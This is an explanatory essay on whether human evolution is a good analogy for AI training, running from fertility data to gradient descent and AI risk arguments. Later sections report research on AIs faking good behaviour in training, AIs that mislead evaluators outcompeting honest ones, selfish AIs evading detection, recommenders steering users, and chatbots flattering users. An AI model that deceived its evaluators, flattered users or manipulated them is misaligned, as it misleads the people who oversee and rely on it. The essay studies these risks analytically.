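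A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size without migration, since slightly more than half of all babies are boys and some girls die before they can have children. By 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas had fallen below this level. They hold 68% of the world's people, as the population magazine N-IUSSP reports in *Did you know?*

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think that fertility for humanity as a whole is probably below replacement for the first time in history. They put the global replacement level nearer 2.20 children per woman, because more children die in poor countries. If they are right, world population will peak at about nine billion around 2056, as IntelliNews reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first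 time* (2026). The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Geruso and Spears report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026) that birth rates have not recovered anywhere that women's average number of children over their lifetimes has fallen low.

Contraception makes small families easy to have, but it doesn't explain why people want them. In a United Nations survey of 14,000 people, which Gulf News describes in *Global fertility crisis*, most said two or three children would be ideal. Many expected to have fewer than they wanted because of money, housing or the lack of a partner. But even the families they wanted were smaller than those in populations without birth control, where women have about six children on average. With modern medicine, nearly all six would live.

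### Status without more children

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining reviewed the evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success or measured ability generally had fewer children. If people's desires still led to reproduction as they once did, those who gained wealth and status should have had more children than others. The exceptions to this pattern were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Biologists who believed that people still use good conditions to spread their genes had mostly cited that generation.

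In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Daniel Pérusse found no correlation between status and number of children in a representative sample of men in Quebec. Pérusse then used how often the men said they had sex to estimate how many children they might have fathered without contraception. Status explained as much as 62% of the variation in this "potential fertility". The men's accounts may be unreliable, especially if men of high status exaggerate more. If they are accurate, they suggest that pursuing status still leads to more sex, as it presumably did for our ancestors, but that the extra sex no longer results in more children.

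Vining's pattern is not universal. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies*, which uses a large American survey that began in 1979, finds that higher income tends to go with more children for men but fewer for women. A rich man may find a wife more easily, or start a second family after a divorce. Even so, the richest men have far fewer children than their wealth would allow.

### Do small families pay off later?

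A small family could still be the better way to spread one's genes if well-educated, prosperous children went on to have many more children. Parents of two have more grandchildren than parents of five only if their children have, on average, over two and a half times as many children as those from the larger family.

Having fewer children does seem to have led to more descendants in the long run in at least one earlier population. *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* draws on family records of nearly half a million people in Quebec from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries. It uses the time between a couple's marriage and their first birth, which is partly a matter of luck, as a sign of how easily they conceived. Couples who conceived more easily had more children, but moderate fertility led to greater reproductive success over the next four generations. Moderate fertility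 in early Quebec still meant a large family by today's standards, so this finding doesn't show that stopping at one or two children would have the same effect.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues used data from 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren. Children from larger families got less schooling and earned less, but the men with the most children still had the most grandchildren. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) later concluded that people in modern economies have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness.

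Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. People who had few children had fewer descendants overall, but those descendants were more successful, across up to four generations. The benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. Wealth might still help a family line survive some rare disaster, but the Swedish records can't be used to check this. On the evidence so far, modern parents who have small families improve their children's careers but spread fewer of their own genes.

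Biologists disagree about which evolved tendencies are responsible for low fertility. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several explanations. One is that selection never shaped a preference for any particular family size, because sex led to children anyway, and contraception then separated the two. Kaplan proposes that people evolved to invest in their children's skills. In a foraging band, parents could usefully teach only so much, but in an economy that pays educated workers more, they can invest almost without limit in each child. Both explanations could be true, and both treat low fertility as a result of old tendencies in new conditions.

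### Selection among today's families

Natural selection still acts on people in rich countries, mainly through how many children they have, since nearly every child now survives to adulthood. Goodman and colleagues found that the number of children people have strongly predicts how many descendants they have several generations later. An allele that makes its carriers slightly more inclined to have children will therefore tend to spread, whether it does so by making them fonder of babies or less inclined to plan ahead.

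Geneticists can already measure such changes, but the changes are slow. In 2017 researchers at deCODE Genetics studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a score based on many alleles that are slightly more common among people who stay longer in education. People with high scores had fewer children, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. Longer schooling became much more common in Iceland over the same period, so other causes easily outweighed the genetic change.

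If a strong inclination to have children passed reliably from parents to children, birth rates could recover faster. In a hypothetical population of 1,000, 1% belong to families where women have three children each, and the rest to families where women have an average of 1.6. If all the children survive, have as many children as their parents did and marry within their own group, the population falls to about 370 after six generations and then starts to grow. By the eighth generation, descendants of the original 1% are in the majority.

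Real families don't stay separate like this, because children of large families often marry people from small ones and adopt the habits of those around them, and any alleles that affect fertility mix in each generation. Geruso and Spears report no recovery in birth rates, but this does not refute the argument, because even countries where birth rates fell early have had only a few generations of low fertility.

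### Does a population of eight billion count as success?

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues what its makers intended. Several have asked whether humans are aligned with natural selection in a similar sense. They agree on most of the facts above but disagree about the answer.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that humans are a great success for evolution, as measured by the number of copies of a species' genes. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. That is reasonable, since there are about eight billion people and perhaps 200,000 wild chimpanzees. The many people without children do not affect the argument, because in most species a large share of individuals never reproduce.

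Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, clever species should have died out in the past. Archaeologists might then have found the ruins of dinosaur cities, and they haven't. But humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology, so the absence of ruins is weak evidence of how often such a species would lose interest in breeding.

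The main objection, from the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre, was that selection favours alleles that gain on their rivals, whether or not the population grows. The population can shrink as such an allele spreads, as it did in the example of the shaded plants. Cannell replied that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are a success on any reasonable one. Another commenter objected to using relative frequency as the measure, since an allele could cut a population from a million to ten and still score perfectly if all ten survivors carried it.

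That example shows that relative frequency is a poor guide to how a species is doing. It can't measure humanity's success at all, because the shares of a gene's alleles add up to 100% whether there are eight billion people or eight thousand. It can only compare alleles, or the people who carry them, with each other.

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre pointed out that technology gives people power, and power helps with almost any goal. Farming and medicine could have multiplied human genes even if nobody cared about genes, so a large population is poor evidence of what people want. Their behaviour once they can get what they want directly is better evidence. Cannell objected that predictions of future decline cannot count against a record of growth. TekhneMakre answered that people's stated intentions are evidence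 about the present, and many people who could raise children say they don't want any.

I find TekhneMakre's point the stronger of the two.

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, reached a conclusion close to Cannell's from a much broader idea of selection, in which selection favours anything that comes into existence and lasts, not only genes. Humans may spread to other stars and last for a very long time, so they could be surprisingly well aligned with selection even though they have few children. Grace doesn't claim that people pursue spread and survival as hard as they could, and accepts that they may destroy themselves first.

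Readers objected that this treats the survival of a group as what selection favours. Survival is also useful for nearly every other goal. A species that wanted only to make music would still have reason to avoid extinction and seek more resources. So if humans settle other planets, that will show that they are capable, but not that they want what selection favoured.

### Sperm banks and children without DNA

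In *A lot of people want kids*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people compete far more for promotions and places at famous universities than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. Sperm banks pay their donors, though men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay to donate. Most tyrants also did not use their power to have thousands of children.

Cannell mentions some exceptions, including men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and some who have broken the law to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that a few such people probably do try to spread their genes. They show that a human brain can have this aim, though it rarely does. Most would-be parents want children they can know and raise, and donating sperm doesn't give them that.

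But many people do want children, and Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to ask what these people want. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child would be immune to every illness and live longer in good health, with the same personality and no harmful side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be delighted, and that nearly everyone would eventually accept the treatment if it were cheap and reliable. If so, people care about their children and not about the DNA in them.

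*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) replies that selection doesn't favour DNA as a substance either. If it did, animals could benefit greatly from packing extra copies of their genome into every cell, which would take few resources. They don't do this, because those copies would not produce more offspring with the same traits. Selection spreads heritable traits, whatever material carries them. A parent who wants a future full of people like themselves therefore wants something close to what selection favoured.

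The strength of this reply depends on how treated children would have children of their own, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. If the new machinery carried each family's traits and passed them on, heredity would continue in a different material, and parents who chose it would lose little that selection ever acted on. If everyone received the same standard machinery, the treatment would end the parents' line of inheritance as completely as sterilisation would. Parents who knowingly accepted that version would show that they don't much care whether their traits continue.

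Infertile couples already face a milder form of this choice. Many adopt or use donated eggs or sperm and love the children no less, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But many also first go through years of expensive treatment in the hope of having a child who is genetically theirs. Part of the reason is that adoption can be slow and difficult, so their behaviour doesn't show exactly how much they value the genetic connection, but it suggests that they often value it to some degree.

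### What the verdict depends on

People who agree about birth rates and sperm banks can still disagree about whether humans do well by the standards of selection, because they score different things:

| What they score | Standard | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Numbers of other great apes | Now | Far ahead |
| Humanity | A steady or growing population | 2100 | Probably failing |
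| A typical person | Having any children | Now | Succeeds |
| A typical person | Having as many as possible | Now | Falls far short |
| An allele | Its share of the next generation | Now | Some rise, others fall |

The choice of standard matters most when judging individuals. Someone with two children has spread their genes much more than an animal with no interest in reproduction would, but much less than they could have. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* said the same of people in general, and added that whether this counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation.

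If we compare humans with other apes, the date at which we judge their success at spreading their genes matters less than it may seem. If fertility stayed at 1.8 births per woman, below the 2.1 needed for replacement, each generation would be about 14% smaller than the last. It would take nearly 70 generations, or around 2,000 years, for eight billion people to become as rare as chimpanzees. Human extinction, or a general replacement of DNA, would change the judgement much sooner.

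Evidence can settle several parts of the dispute. It has largely ruled out the idea that small families in modern societies lead to more descendants, since they did not in either Albuquerque or Sweden. Future records will show whether selection raises birth rates again. Psychologists could also ask prospective parents about both versions of the DNA treatment, although answers about an imaginary technology might not predict what people would do.

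No such study could show whether we should measure the success of a species or of a person, whether two children are enough to count as success, or whether descendants without DNA would count. Every gene that selection has acted on in animals was made of DNA, so the past fits "spread your DNA" and "spread your heritable traits" equally well.

TekhneMakre eventually stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no goals. TekhneMakre's narrower claim was that a process that selected for one thing produced minds that try to achieve something else. This is about what individuals try to do, so a large human population can't refute it. For nearly everyone, spreading their genes is at most one aim among many.

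## How closely does training by gradient descent resemble natural selection?

Human evolution is a guide to AI only as far as gradient descent works like natural selection. Both processes improve something through a long series of small steps, and neither plans ahead. But they find those steps differently, and each step of gradient descent can draw on far more information. Gradient descent also changes the network itself, whereas selection changes genes.

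### Trial and error as gradient descent

The earlier example was a network with a single parameter *w*, which should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. Gradient descent calculated the slope of the loss and moved *w* from 1 to 1.8 in one step. A computer could also train this network without calculating a slope. It could repeatedly add a small random number, positive or negative, to *w*, measure the loss again, and keep the change only if the loss fell. It would keep the increases and reject the decreases, so *w* would climb towards 3.

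Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that trial and error of this kind turns into gradient descent as the random changes become very small. In their scheme, a computer changes every parameter of one network by an independent random amount. It always accepts a change that lowers the loss. It sometimes accepts one that raises the loss, but less often the more harmful the change is. A single run wanders, but the average over many runs follows gradient descent, in which each parameter moves by a fixed multiple of its slope. That multiple is

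βσ²/2

where σ is the typical size of a random change and β sets how strictly the computer rejects harmful ones. The proof covers networks of any design, and simulations showed the same match for changes that were small but not vanishingly so.

Trial and error is much slower, though. If σ is 0.01 and β is 1, *w* at first rises by an average of only 0.0008 per trial, and takes about 1,300 trials to get as far as gradient descent did in one step. In large networks, nearly all of a random change goes in useless directions. If the computer accepts only changes that don't raise the loss, a network progresses by an average of about 0.4σ per trial, however many parameters it has, while a typical random change to a million parameters has a length of 1,000σ.

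Similar reasoning applies to an idealised organism. Suppose a parent splits into two slightly mutated offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the parent of the next generation. On average, each generation then moves the genome in the direction that raises fitness fastest, as long as several assumptions hold:

| Assumption | In real populations | Effect on the match |
|---|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness | Fitness depends on rivals and changing conditions | The slope keeps changing, as when a program trains against itself |
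| The genome is a fixed list of smoothly varying numbers | DNA has four letters and can grow or shrink | There is no exact slope, only differences between variants |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some are much more common than others | Change departs from the steepest route |
| Mutations are tiny | Some have large effects | Selection follows the slope only roughly |
| There is one family line, without sex | Many variants compete and mix | The simple proof no longer applies |

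The match can hold without the last assumption in two cases. In the first, the population is large and mutations are so rare that each one spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next arises. In the second, sex mixes the population so thoroughly that each mutation succeeds or fails by its own average effect, provided the population never splits into separate species. Real organisms don't fully meet any of the assumptions in the table. Whitelam and colleagues also say that schemes with interacting populations of networks, or with mutations that alter a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

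### One equation for both

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from whole populations instead. He rewrites the Price equation as

Δ*θ* = **M***f* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* stands for the average traits of a population or the parameters of a network, and Δ*θ* is their change in one step. The force *f* is the slope of performance, meaning how much fitness or reward changes with each trait or parameter. The metric **M** determines how far a slope of a given size moves *θ*. The bias *b* covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which carries some of a network's previous movement into the next step. The last term, *ξ*, is random noise.

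The wolf example and the one-parameter network both multiply a slope by a number that sets how far to move. In the imagined population of four wolves with legs of 80 or 90 cm, relative fitness rises by 0.1 for each extra centimetre of leg, and the variance in leg length is 25 cm². Multiplying the two gives an increase of 2.5 cm in average leg length, as before. In the network, the slope has a size of 16, and multiplying it by 0.05 gives the first step of 0.8.

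Those numbers have different origins, however. For the wolves, the number is the variance in leg length already present in the population. If all the wolves had legs of the same length, the variance would be zero, and selection could not lengthen them even if longer legs would be very useful. Traits can also vary together, so if long-legged wolves tended to have large ears, selection for speed would enlarge their ears too. Gradient descent needs no variation among networks, because it calculates the slope from a single network, and engineers choose the number that sets how far to move.

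The law is a way of dividing any change into parts, and Frank says it "is not an empirical hypothesis". It applies equally to Newton's method for finding the peak of a curve and to updating probabilities in light of evidence. Two processes that fit the law can produce different results, just as two companies that both calculate profit as income minus costs can sell different goods.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) describes another calculation that the two processes share. Suppose a farmer's 10 sheep give 3 kg of wool each, and a year later 12 sheep give 4 kg each. Of the extra 18 kg, 6 kg come from having two more sheep at the old yield, and 12 kg come from the 1 kg increase in yield across all 12 sheep. Fisher's fundamental theorem divides a change in mean fitness in the same way. It counts the part due to changes in allele frequencies, holding each allele's average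 effect constant.

Backpropagation calculates the slopes in a neural network by working backwards from the error through the layers. Each slope is how much one parameter affects the error when the others stay fixed. Frank argues that selection implicitly does something similar, because successful reproduction makes the alleles that contributed to it more common. But backpropagation finds every slope in a single backward pass, while selection happens only as carriers of different alleles live, breed and die.

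### Learning only from a score

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours could evolve in a reasonable number of generations. In his 2009 model, which *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) summarises, each organism has a rule that gives a yes-or-no response to every condition it might meet. A bacterium's rule might determine when it makes an enzyme. An ideal rule would give the best response to every condition. Mutation supplies a limited number of variants of the current rule, and selection keeps variants that match the ideal rule more closely.

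Selection can measure this agreement only as an overall score. A bacterium that responds correctly in 75% of conditions has a correlation with the ideal of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the score doesn't show which conditions it got wrong. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that any set of rules that can evolve in this model can also be learned from correlations alone, by proposing guesses and being told roughly how well each one correlates with the right answers. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) also gives his converse, that some evolutionary process can reach whatever a learner can work out in this way. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the result to cases where the ideal rule changes over time.

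Some simple rules are practically impossible to learn this way. Suppose 50 chemicals each come and go at random, and a bacterium should respond only when an odd number of a particular 25 are present. A mutant whose rule uses 24 of the right chemicals is correct half the time, which is no better than chance, so selection can't favour it for being close. The right set would have to arise by chance from over 100 trillion possible sets of 25.

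When the loss is the average squared error, the right answers affect each parameter's slope only through their correlation with the way the output would change if that parameter changed. Gradient descent therefore has less of an advantage here than it seems to, even though the computer compares the network's outputs with the right answers one by one. Ordinary neural networks also have great difficulty with large versions of the chemical puzzle. In this respect the two processes differ less in the kind of information they use than in the amount. Valiant's organisms supply one correlation per mutant, while gradient descent gets one for every parameter at every step.

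### How much can each step teach?

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website for their book. The human genome has about three billion DNA letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record. The whole genome therefore fits into about 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive. Yudkowsky and Soares say selection could add only a handful of bits per generation.

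A simple count shows why the number is small. If couples have eight children each and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one child in four. Picking one out of four takes two bits, but selection supplies less than that because some deaths are accidents that carry no information about genes. Sex may let a population gain more information by bringing together useful alleles from different families.

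The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 800 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as a human genome. Each batch of training text gives a slope for every parameter. Many of these slopes contain overlapping information, and together they can't contain more than the text, but one batch can hold millions of words. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches than natural selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

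They think this affects what kind of mind each process produces. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends before they were clever enough to judge when they could safely betray someone. Genes had no room for a complete guide to deception, so genuine friendliness was a simple solution. A large network has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it could imitate friendliness without being friendly.

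Critics reply that gradient descent also has a strong tendency to find simple solutions. They see no particular reason to expect a network trained by gradient descent to be less simple than the same network trained by mutation and selection. They think the narrow limit arises because selection has to work through a genome. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent keeps some bias towards simplicity. They add that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks, because it can change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed structure.

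### Is evolution like training, or like designing the training?

A human brain has many trillions of connections, far too many for a genome to specify one by one. Instead, genes guide the growth of a brain that then learns from experience, which is called within-lifetime learning. A baby of English parents who grows up among Japanese speakers will speak Japanese. Parents do not pass on what they have learned to their children through their genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network's connections directly, and the finished network keeps them.

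Researchers therefore disagree about which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of AI development:

| In living things | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like designing the training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers' choices |
| Genes | The network's parameters | The training code, including the reward |
| Within-lifetime learning | What a finished network picks up in use | Gradient descent |

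Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare evolution with training itself. They describe both as processes that blindly adjust something inside a system until it behaves as required, though they accept that evolution adjusts genes and training adjusts parameters.

Their critics compare evolution with designing the training. If evolution were like the training itself, selection would have trained humans on fruit and honey, and their tastes would then have led them astray in a world with ice cream. But modern ice cream lovers did not grow up among foragers. They tasted ice cream, found it rewarding and learned to want more. This is like training a new network on new data, which usually changes behaviour more than moving a finished network to a new setting does. An adult forager who suddenly arrived in a modern city would be a better comparison for the finished network.

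Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar view in an answer to CuriousApe11's online question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023). He thinks evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, by searching through brain structures and reward functions. He contrasts this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give within-lifetime learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to the psychologists. He still accepts evolution as an example of how a system trained with some reward need not want to maximise it, or even know what it is.

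Whether natural selection is more like training or like designing the training depends on the animal and the trait. Genes determine much of the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. The male jewel beetles that courted beer bottles presumably did not have to learn what a female looks like, so selection had shaped their response much as training shapes a network's. For a person's political opinions, selection is clearly more like designing the training. Human appetites fall in between, because genes make sweetness pleasurable but people learn from experience to crave a particular dessert.

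Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined natural selection and gradient descent in a simulation. Each network inherited a set of starting parameters and then trained briefly by gradient descent. The networks that performed best after training left the most offspring, which inherited their parent's starting parameters with small random changes, but not what the parent had learned.

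On one task, networks had to match items such as birds and plants with their attributes. Over 4,000 generations, selection reduced the number of passes through the training data that the networks needed to learn the task from 1,597 to 148, but did not improve their performance before training. On another task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks did no better than untrained ones. The journal eLife called the evidence incomplete. The simulated genome also listed every starting parameter, which a real genome has no room to do.

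Some AI systems also learn at two levels. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Gradient descent produced this ability, much as selection produced brains that learn. In another answer to CuriousApe11's question, Charlie Steiner suggests that if future systems learn a lot this way, evolution may be a better comparison for their training than human learning is.

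### How far ahead does training reward results?

The selection horizon for most human traits is a few generations. The closest equivalent in AI training is the episode. In a 2023 report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about results. This period may differ from what engineers call an episode, such as one game or conversation.

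Suppose engineers train an AI sales assistant on the ratings customers give at the end of each conversation. Exaggerating a product's merits may raise the rating but lead the customer to return the product next month. If nothing that happens next month affects training, training favours the exaggeration. The assistant could still come to care about returns, but training would not reward it for doing so. The period over which an output's consequences can affect training is even shorter when a language model learns to predict text, because the text is already written and the model's guess about one word can't change the words that follow.

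Engineers can also make later rewards count for less within an episode by multiplying each reward by a discount factor once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. With a factor of zero, only the immediate reward counts. Relatedness in an outbred family works like a discount factor of one half per generation.

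Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't always keep a system from pursuing later rewards, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose whether to give up a small reward to get a larger one in the next round. With a discount factor of zero, it should never have given up the small reward. Basic learning methods generally behaved as intended, but one, Q-learning, sometimes failed.

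The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to the learners' settings. Many learners then began making the sacrifice. The reward and the discount factor had not changed, but learners that invested in later rounds were doing better by the time the best were copied. This copying was a form of selection, and it favoured results over a longer period than each learner's own training did.

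A second test used a prediction task in which the best guess for each of two random numbers was always zero. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Again, systems trained only by basic gradient descent didn't use this, but adding population-based training often led them to do so. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the added method changed users' interests sooner and to a greater extent. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations would change interests, it doesn't show how large the effect would be on real people.

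Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy: moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that had made a sacrifice was elsewhere when the benefit arrived. Migration similarly weakens selection for building a lasting nest. The remedy worked in the two simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

AI companies also compare finished models, sometimes after months of use, and build on those that did well. Results can therefore matter over a longer period than any single training episode.

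### Natural selection among AI models

A separate claim is that AI models themselves will evolve by natural selection. This claim doesn't depend on gradient descent resembling selection. Even if each model turned out exactly as its makers intended, the models that spread could still be the ones whose makers had the fewest scruples.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. There are many AI systems and they differ, new systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs, data and code or imitate successful rivals, and some systems spread more widely than others. Heredity in this sense doesn't require exact copying, because the Price equation needs only some similarity between generations.

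Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, a company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid being caught. The rival's AI has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. As companies hand over more decisions to stay competitive, people have less power to reverse the trend. AI generations could eventually take minutes, so selection might act very quickly.

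Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The important factor is who controls reproduction, and at present people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw. AI development also differs from typical natural selection because engineers make large, planned changes rather than small, random ones like mutations, and because good ideas pass freely between companies, so there are no separate family lines.

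Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs and may want lethal AI for war. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous. Unlike him, they think that as long as people choose which systems to keep, competition between companies is not enough to produce selfish AIs.

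The reply is strongest when the people selecting AIs can recognise the traits they want to remove. An AI might hide its selfishness from them, but Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish. But selection can begin to favour deception without a selfish motive. If some models happen to mislead their evaluators and get better ratings as a result, developers who rely on those ratings will build on those models.

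*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of AIs that design their own successors. An AI's fitness is the amount of computing power its successors receive, which people control. Biological mutations are mostly small and reversible, but an AI might design something quite unlike itself, so Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree.

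Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each AI designs only one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness can fall towards zero. A design's long-run success depends on the average growth of its whole line of descendants, so a design that does badly at first can still succeed, as the *E. coli* lineages did.

Harris finds that such a decline can't happen if every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which makes only identical copies. The best design so far then can't disappear. If its copies have a fitness of 1.5 and those of another design 1.2, the ratio of their numbers grows by a quarter in each generation, or about 87-fold in 20 generations. As long as fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value any reachable design can have.

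An AI's fitness can come from things other than its usefulness to people. Suppose an AI can gain up to five points of fitness by being useful and up to three more by misleading its evaluators. An AI that gains all eight points multiplies 1.6 times as fast as an honest AI that scores five. If the two types start out equally common, the honest type makes up less than 1% of the population after ten generations. Harris proves that selection pushes both contributions to their maximum when they add together and evolve independently.

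Harris suggests allocating computing power to AIs by their performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, although AIs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. The model leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of their designs. It also does not let people and AIs respond to each other's behaviour, so evaluators who caught a deceptive AI could not change how they test the next one.

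## Does human evolution show that trained AIs will have goals nobody intended?

Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that want something else, but not how often this happens or whether AI developers could prevent it. Writers on AI risk have drawn increasingly strong conclusions from this example over the years.

### From teaching example to central argument

In his 2007 essays, Yudkowsky used evolution largely as an exercise in prediction. Selection has a simple criterion, relative reproductive success, yet biologists had often predicted its results wrongly, for example by expecting animals to have fewer young for the good of the group. He thought that people who couldn't predict the results of one simple criterion should distrust their guesses about more complicated ones.

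Discussions of humans and evolution later produced the term "optimization daemon", for an optimiser that arises unplanned inside a system that another optimiser built. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term in 2019 because it made such systems sound human. They used evolution to explain their own terms, and then based their argument on features of machine learning. They also distinguished two ways for an AI to end up with a goal nobody intended. Outer alignment fails when the criterion that developers write down does not express what they want, and inner alignment fails when the AI learns a goal that differs from that criterion. The human case illustrates only inner alignment failure, because natural selection had no developers whose intentions its criterion could fail to express.

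Soares gives evolution a larger role in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He points out that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of good meals with calculations about fitness. He expects an AI's good behaviour in training to break down in a similar way once the AI becomes far more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the argument to the general public. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", which uses evolution to warn anyone who hopes to get friendly AIs by selecting those that act friendly. According to the economist Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the book's core claim is that knowing that selection or training produced a mind tells you little about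 what it will want in other conditions. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference can grow, as when the mismatch between taste and health became large only once people could make Oreos.

### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection built human minds by keeping whatever led to reproduction.
2. Those minds pursue other things, which in modern conditions often don't lead to reproduction.
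3. AI training also keeps whatever scores well, and many different goals can score equally well.
4. Trained AIs will therefore tend to have goals that their developers didn't intend.
5. Capable AIs will act in conditions unlike those of their training, where the difference will matter.
6. A very capable AI with even slightly wrong goals would destroy most of what people value.

People who accept "the evolution argument" may be accepting any of three claims, which need different amounts of support:

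| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Selection can produce a mind with goals other than its criterion | The human case (steps 1 and 2) |
| AI training is likely to do the same | Training resembles selection in the respects that caused the human mismatch (steps 3 to 5) |
| The result is nearly certain, and disastrous | No available training method prevents the mismatch, and what remains of it is fatal (a stronger step 4, and step 6) |

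Almost nobody disputes that trained AIs can have goals nobody intended. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which attacks the argument from evolution, accepts this, but it argues that evolution can show us little more.

The book defends the strongest of the three claims. A reviewer who agrees with about half of it complains, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, that it proves "a fair bit less than what it states" and relies on two premises it never makes explicit. Some arithmetic shows how demanding near certainty is. If each of steps 3 to 6 has a 90% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 66% chance. To reach 95%, each step would have to be almost 99% certain. (An AI disaster could also come about in other ways, so a weak step here doesn't make the world safe.)

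### Developers can choose the training cases

According to step 3, many goals can score equally well in training. This is true of any fixed set of training cases, but developers can add cases in which the goals lead to different behaviour.

Suppose developers train an AI to comment on student essays, and teachers rate its comments. The AI might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to please the student. If every essay in training is good, both goals lead to praise and training favours neither. If some essays are bad, training favours flattery when the teachers reward kind comments, and honesty when they reward honest criticism.

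Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution couldn't select against a desire for ice cream because ice cream didn't exist. Our ancestors were like an AI that has seen only good essays and so was never trained on bad ones. Developers who see an AI doing something they don't want can penalise it. Evolution also wasn't aimed at making human desires hold up in new conditions, so its failure resembles that of a developer who makes no effort to solve the problem.

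Yudkowsky and Soares think the ambiguity is harder to remove than this suggests. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they argue that the training data for language models doesn't separate being helpful from getting people to say the model is helpful. They think this is partly why chatbots have flattered users, sometimes enough to feed a psychosis. In the essay example, a teacher who rewards honest criticism rules out the goal of pleasing the student, but not the goal of pleasing the teacher. To rule that out too, developers need essays that the teachers misjudge, rated by someone who knows better.

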